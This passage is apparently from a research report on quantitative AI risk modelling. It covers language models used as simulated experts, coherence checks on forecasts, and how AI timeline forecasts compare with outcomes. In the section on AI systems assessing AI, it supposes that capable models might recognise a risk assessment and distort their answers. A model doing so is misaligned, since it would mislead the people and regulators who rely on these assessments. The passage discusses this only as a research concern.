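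The code doesn't define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it is. The code also accepts qualitative estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", in place of numbers. A company could therefore plausibly comply with a detailed simulation, a network or a table of bands. The phrase "state of the art" also doesn't make clear whether the company must justify an assumption of independence.

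American state laws specify the harms to be assessed more precisely than the methods for assessing them. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments. It defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how they handle severe harms such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The $1 billion threshold gives modellers a definite quantity to estimate, but it doesn't settle how probable such an event must be before a developer has to act. Two competent teams could also still give a regulator estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

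## Language models as estimators and checkers

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, estimated AI's effect for eight of SaferAI's nine cyber models. Human experts would have taken far longer. Murray and colleagues found that a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the risk, and few such people exist. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and developers may release a stronger AI system before it ends. A language model can answer the same questions with far less time and labor, and can answer them again when the evidence changes.

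### How a simulated expert answers

In SaferAI's method, a language model first reads a benchmark task and describes what else an AI system could probably do if it could solve that task. The language model then reads about the attackers, their target and one step of the attack, and estimates how often the step would succeed if the attackers had such a system. The researchers ask it for a lowest and a highest plausible value, a check on whether the result makes sense, and a final probability with reasons. They also tell it that it has been overconfident in the past. They repeat this with five invented experts, such as a "Red Team Operator" who stages practice attacks on large companies, and average the answers.

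Murray and colleagues summarise four tests of this method by Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI. In the first, the language model read descriptions of hacking puzzles and predicted how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them. Its predictions reflected differences in difficulty. In the second, its estimates of an attack's success rose with the difficulty of the puzzles that the attackers' AI system could solve. The third test varied the attackers' skill and the target's defences, and the estimates changed in sensible directions. In the fourth, the trend in the model's estimates and the reasons for them closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

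The second and third tests check only whether the estimates move in the right direction. If the true success rates for three AI systems were 30%, 50% and 70%, an estimator that gave estimates of 3%, 5% and 7% would pass. The second test may also have been easy to pass, because SaferAI's usual prompt includes the fastest human time for each puzzle, which shows which puzzles are hard.

A language model's agreement with one group of experts is weak evidence of its accuracy if expert groups disagree. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two panels of experts estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of different strengths. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to simulated panels, the one that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1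 differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points. It must therefore have differed from the second by at least 11.6 points, and nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth.

SaferAI also compared its simulated experts with the nine people who worked on the ransomware model. The two sets of probabilities were close, but Murray and colleagues report that the language model often gave much lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers. Its ranges were narrower too. Its estimate of total risk was also lower, and the gap grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. If the human experts were right, the eight risk models without human estimates probably understate the risk from stronger AI systems.

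### Tests with known answers

The true probability that a ransomware gang will succeed is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on known benchmark scores. They hid one AI system's score on a benchmark of security tasks, showed a simulated panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, panels that used GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyber report, so the check was not completely independent.

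Most of the improvement depended on the names of the AI systems. When the researchers hid the names, the predictions were little or no better than noise. The language models' predictions were therefore based mainly on prior information about which AI systems are strong. That information is useful, but it is quite different from information about how a criminal gang would use an AI system. The panellists' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

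Assigning different expert personas to a language model added little variety to the answers. In a rerun of the ransomware study, different personas on the same language model gave first-round answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different language models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the panellists received a summary of the first round, the gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. A modeller who saw only the final answers from one language model might mistake their close agreement for confidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread and the differences between language models as better signs of uncertainty.

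Reading the simulated experts' reasons uncovered a badly worded question. The information sheet for the ransomware study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question about the size of the ransom was meant to cover only victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each language model started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

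Trying out questions on language models could save human experts a lot of time. But the researchers looked for a misunderstanding because the models' answers differed from the human ones, so they would have missed a question that people and models misread in the same way.

Agreement was worse in a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the human experts' median was 120 millimetres. Both language models gave about 65, even though the human study came out in 2019 and they may well have seen its results in training.

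All these tests use a model's success on one kind of question to justify trusting it on another. Hullman and Broska (2026), who study simulated answers in research on human behaviour, call this approach "validate-then-simulate" and class it as heuristic. They find little consensus on how to show that such answers are valid. The two kinds of question are especially different for AI risk, because models are tested on known benchmark scores but needed for questions about criminals.

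### Priors from language models

A language model can also supply a prior, the starting distribution that a modeller updates with data. Suppose a hospital wants to predict infections from patients' age and temperature but has few records. A linear model gives age and temperature each a weight, and the prior describes how plausible different weights are before anyone looks at the records. According to Jackson and colleagues, the AutoElicit method of Capstick and colleagues uses a language model to write such priors, and experts can improve them by describing what they know in ordinary language.

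A prior needs a strength as well as a central value. Suppose a language model suggests that attackers complete a certain step 60% of the time, but two out of ten volunteers complete it in a small trial. If the modeller treats the prior as worth 20 observations, the combined estimate is (12 + 2) / (20 + 10), or 47%. If the prior is worth only two observations, the estimate is (1.2 + 2) / (2 + 10), or 27%. An overconfident prior can therefore outweigh the only real data.

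Selby and colleagues found that language models could produce informative priors, but these were biased towards situations common in the models' training data. Different models also gave inconsistent priors, and the researchers had trouble validating any of them without known answers. These weaknesses are serious for new AI risks, which past text rarely covers. AutoElicit was tested on well-defined prediction tasks such as classifying patients, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the quantities in an AI risk model may be much more ambiguous.

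### One question, 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 AI Impacts survey's general question about extinction risk. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access. The whole exercise cost about $35.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
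|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The language models' estimates vary less than the researchers' partly because each model's figure is a mean of several answers, while each researcher gave only one. Kauk's reliability figures suggest that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

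Developers' locations made a modest difference to the estimates. A Chinese language model would have given about 12% where a comparable US one gave 10%, although a joint test of all the regions was not statistically significant at the usual level. Price mattered more, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% for language models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens (pieces of words) to 13.2% for those that cost $16. More expensive language models are usually more capable, so perhaps their answers reflect some knowledge of what AI can do. The models could also have learned more from what people have written about AI risk.

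The agreement is poor evidence that the true risk is near 10%. Language models learn from much of the same text, including reports of earlier surveys, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or other experts. If the errors of any two estimators have a correlation of ρ, then n of them contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

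With 241 language models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent estimates is about two. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives fewer than ten. Newer language models agree more closely than older ones, so someone who asks several chatbots may mostly get the same opinion repeated. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

### Automated coherence checks

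A computer program can check whether a language model's forecasts are consistent with each other without knowing the outcomes. It takes some forecasting questions, writes others that are logically related to them, and asks the model for a probability for each. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a set of such checks.

| Check | Linked questions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
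| Negation | A; not A | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | A in two different wordings | The probabilities are equal |
| Consequence | A; something that must be true if A is | The second is at least as probable as the first |
| And/or | A; B; both; at least one | P(A) + P(B) = P(both) + P(at least one) |

The AI Impacts questions about tasks and occupations together form one consequence check. Human respondents would tire of hundreds of such questions, and might notice how the questions are linked and adjust their answers. A language model can answer each question in a new conversation, with no record of its other answers.

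We can use the betting argument from the section on joint distributions to measure the size of a contradiction in money. Let A be "an AI system passes a certain test by December" and B be "its developer releases it by December". Suppose a language model gives probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.4 for both and 0.9 for at least one. Each answer looks reasonable, but the first two add up to 1.1 and the last two to 1.3, when the sums should be equal.

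Suppose the language model has to trade $1 tickets at these prices. An arbitrageur, who looks for prices that guarantee a profit, buys the tickets on A and B for a total of $1.10 and sells the tickets on "both" and "at least one" for a total of $1.30. Each pair of tickets pays $2 if both events happen, $1 if only one happens, and nothing if neither happens. The payments always cancel out, so the arbitrageur keeps $0.20.

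Removing the contradiction also guarantees better accuracy. Raising the first two answers by 0.05 and lowering the last two by 0.05 gives 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.85, which satisfy the rule. Whatever happens, the four squared errors then add up to 0.01 less than before, so the average Brier score improves by 0.0025. This gain is tiny, even though the contradiction would guarantee a bettor a profit of 20 cents on bets that each pay a dollar. If coherent forecasters are much more accurate than incoherent ones, the main reason must be that the same skill makes them both coherent and accurate.

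Coherence remains a weak test, because a model that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies all four rules in the table. Training a language model to do well on these checks might therefore make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

These checks apply only to stated probabilities. A language model could also read a risk model's code or look for missing steps in its argument, and researchers could measure how well it does this by planting errors, as they have done to test how well people check spreadsheets. They would also need to count false alarms. Suppose 4 of a risk model's 100 assumptions are wrong, and the language model flags 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. It would raise about 13 objections, of which fewer than four would be correct. The list could still help a human reviewer with time to go through it, but it would be a poor substitute for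 the reviewer.

### When AI systems assess AI

Some participants in the 2026 workshop on risk modelling were uneasy about simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues call the problem circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks the modeller wants to assess. One danger is shared ignorance. GPT-5.1's training text ends in September 2024, so it must judge later AI systems by what earlier ones could do unless the prompt supplies newer evidence. A second danger is that more capable AI systems may recognise a risk assessment and give answers that distort it.

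This circularity can extend to research on the estimates. Claude Opus 5.5 helped Kauk with the coding, analysis and writing of the 241-model study. Kauk checked its work and published the raw answers, so others can repeat the analysis without Claude.

Jackson and colleagues don't think circularity rules out simulated experts, because human experts are so scarce. They call for rigorous validation, a variety of methods and human oversight. Using language models from several developers would help with errors specific to one developer's models, but not with errors that come from shared training data. SaferAI had one expert review all the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. This is sensible, but the spreadsheet experiments suggest that one reviewer will miss a lot. A stronger check would be to have human experts answer a random sample of the questions before they see the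 simulated answers.

Policymakers may trust simulated experts less than human ones even where both perform equally well. Uplift trials could give them better grounds for deciding how much to trust each. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions from their risk models before researchers run such trials in cybersecurity. If human and simulated experts both predicted how much an AI system would help volunteers with one step of an attack, the trial would show which group's predictions were closer to the measured result.

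## AI forecasts compared with what happened

Some AI forecasts have now reached their target dates, so researchers can examine whether writing down the assumptions made them more accurate. The evidence so far is weak because most comparisons cover only a few questions and forecasters often grade their own work.

### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, the best-known AI timeline model of its day. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how it worked. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra made several guesses at how many operations it would take to train a human-level system, for example by comparison with the computing power of the human brain, and combined them in a weighted average. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow. With steady growth, the wait is:

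years = log(compute required / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

The growth factor is the product of the growth in spending, in computing power per dollar and in the efficiency of training methods. The model's median date was 2053, which Astral Codex Ten considers about twenty years too late. Nobody has yet built the system in question, so this error is measured against today's forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

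The inputs are easier to check because several years of data now exist. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs with figures from the research group Epoch AI.

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in spending on training | Close |
| Growth in computing power per dollar | Close |
| Growth in the length of training runs | Left out of the model |
| Growth in the efficiency of training methods | Assumed about 30% a year, measured about 200% |

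The last input, the rate at which methods improve, caused most of the error. By Epoch AI's figures, computing power alone grows 3.6-fold a year. If methods improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.7-fold a year, and if they improve by 200%, it grows 10.8-fold. A ten-billion-fold increase then takes 14.9 years at the slower rate and 9.7 at the faster one. The slower rate makes the wait 54% longer, whatever the size of the increase, or 88% longer if computing power only doubles each year. Applied to the 33 years between 2020 and 2053, these ratios imply that this input accounts for 12 to 15 years of the error. The estimate is rough because it assumes steady growth for decades.

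Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which let AI speed up its own development, moved the median by ten years, to 2043. This shift can't simply be added to the shift from the other correction, because the two interact.

Cotra based the 30% mainly on a study of image recognition. The study found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative system that nobody has trained. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and AlexNet's task was an easy one. In the calculation with 3.6-fold growth, her choice of a slower rate accounts for about 5 of the 12 years, and the AlexNet figure accounts for the other 7.

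Cotra had written that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component and expected many readers to want to change it. Stating the assumptions explicitly helped readers see where an error was likely, though it didn't make the date accurate. Crox could replace one number and keep the rest, which would have been impossible if the forecast had been only a guess of 2053.

### Questions that have come due

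*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd belongs to the LEAP panel, and some of the forecasts are his own.

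| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
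| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than those of most other forecasters, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows. He did better on the time horizon, where he predicted six hours.

However, four of the five questions are about the end of 2026, and Todd was writing in October. By then, forecasts on those questions could already have been proved too low, but not too high. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may still turn out to be too high.

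The five results also aren't independent evidence, since faster AI progress raises all of them. If each pair of forecast errors has a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for language models gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent results. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything, either, since Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

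The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems, in about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

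He traces his early mistakes to two assumptions. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the new one didn't last, but it did. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. After a rise from 2% to 4%, adding two points per step gives a forecast of 8% two steps later, while doubling gives 16%. Writing down the growth equation would have exposed this second mistake, but it wouldn't have settled the first, which was a judgement about whether a recent trend would continue.

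### AI 2027 against simple extrapolation

The AI 2027 scenario made unusually specific predictions, and its authors have graded them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months after its start would happen after 27 to 34 months. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

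The scenario followed its authors' most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians, so by their own account progress would probably be slower than in the scenario. A pace below 100% is therefore less of a failure than it sounds. However, a single scenario can't receive a Brier score, combining many predictions into one pace lets fast results offset slow ones, and the authors did the grading themselves.

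We can check whether the model behind AI 2027 added anything by comparing its main curve with plain trend lines. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's original trend was one doubling every seven months, and that METR also noted the pace since 2024 might be one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. The table extends each trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute time horizon in February 2025, without any speed-up from AI research.

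| Method | 80% horizon in April 2026 | 80% horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 2.8 hours | 128 hours |
| AI 2027's curve, with each doubling 10% quicker | 2.9 hours | 9,900 hours |

The horizon actually reached three hours in April 2026. METR had changed its test suite in the meantime, so the match is less exact than it looks, but the long-run trend was clearly too slow. The accelerating curve was no more accurate than the four-month line. For 2028, the four-month line predicts a horizon of about three weeks of work and the accelerating curve about five years, but fourteen months of data could hardly distinguish them.

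Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests trend lines by checking how well each predicts data it wasn't fitted to. On three of four measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line fitted to the data since 2023. Two separate straight lines predicted best. Simple extrapolation therefore works well if the forecaster chooses the right past period to extrapolate from, which was the main difficulty in early 2025.

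Whether these forecasts were right also depends on whether the question was about benchmarks or real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. He reports that from June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or extended METR trends implied. Someone could therefore have forecast the length of benchmark tasks AI could complete almost perfectly and still have misjudged how useful the systems would be. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable figures.

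### METR's estimate of acceleration

Anthropic let METR staff spend eleven weeks inside the company, where they reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI systems' performance on tasks with a clearly specified goal at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was nearer 1.3 or 3.

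The main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index had been rising by about 15 points a year and then sped up to about 29. METR estimates the ratio of the new rate to the old one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' systems gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. The confidence interval is therefore narrower than the range METR gets by varying its analysis, as is also true of its time horizons.

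METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check this estimate. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

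Two outside analyses show how much depends on the model used to interpret the estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Better training methods are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but small changes to her assumptions would change her estimate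 a lot, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and this also speeds up progress. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

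If AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. The labour gain alone would have made it only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast, an increase 38% as large. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but experiments use compute too, so this doesn't rule out a contribution from research compute.

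### The update of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read the report as implying that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past pace. A pace of 1.9 times normal is an increase of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that increase is about 0.7. With Tadepalli's share of less than 50%, the same calculation gives a pace of less than 1.45.

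Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Forecasts made without a model did no better. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. If METR is right, the AI Futures Project had also changed an assumption in the wrong direction when it lowered the early speed-up from AI in its December 2025 model.

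Lifland and colleagues kept the model's equations and parameter ranges unchanged. They discarded the simulation runs that didn't match METR's estimate and read the dates from the rest. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's August version would have reached 1.7.

The main milestone was the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of being reached before 2029. The table compares the filtered model with simpler methods.

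| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

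All of the update's authors now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The simpler methods offer some support, but most rely on data from Anthropic or on the same METR report, so they could share its mistakes. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the update, thezvi puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

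Filtering is a legitimate way to update a model, but here it treats a very uncertain estimate as if it were a measurement. Suppose the true speed-up is either 1.3 or 1.7, and the model gives 1.7 a 4% chance. If METR's findings are five times as likely when 1.7 is true, Bayes' rule raises its probability to:

(0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96 × 1) = 17%

Keeping only the runs near 1.7 amounts to raising their probability from 4% to 100%. The 4% may well have been too low to take seriously, but in that case the model was wrong, and every remaining run comes from that model.

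A surprise should reduce trust in the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model's structure was sound. A speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance under that structure and, the forecaster thought, a 30% chance under some better one. If the speed-up really is 1.7, the probability that the structure is sound falls to (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3), or 55%. The filtered date of February 2027 assumes that the structure is sound, so it applies only to that 55%. Filtering can only choose among explanations already in the model. If extra research compute caused much of the acceleration and the model attributes it to more capable AI, all the surviving runs will have AI systems that are too capable, and their dates will be too early.

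In the median surviving run, AI's judgement about which research to pursue matched that of a median researcher by September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, however, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. These statements are in some tension, but both can be true because good judgement doesn't guarantee the ability to work alone. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, so the typical run that passed the first filter had evidently sped up more abruptly. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

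The AI Futures Project has argued that intuition combined with modelling is better than intuition alone. Its record could eventually test this, since it publishes both the model's forecasts and the ones its forecasters make after adjusting them. So far, the model has helped in one way that intuition usually doesn't, by giving a probability in advance. That probability was below 4%, so everyone could see that the forecasters had been surprised and by how much.

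### From near-term questions to distant ones

Accuracy on benchmark questions is weak evidence of who is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, but this doesn't show that their extinction forecast is too low by a similar amount.

A hypothetical superforecaster might give very advanced AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and put the overall chance of extinction at 0.38%. The implied chance of extinction if it arrives is 0.38% / 0.9, or 0.42%. Becoming certain that it will arrive would therefore raise the overall estimate only to 0.42%. To reach the experts' 3%, this person would have to become about seven times as pessimistic about what happens after AI arrives, and a FrontierMath score is hardly evidence about that. An earlier arrival might justify more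 pessimism by leaving less time to make AI safe, but none of the resolved questions tested how much more.
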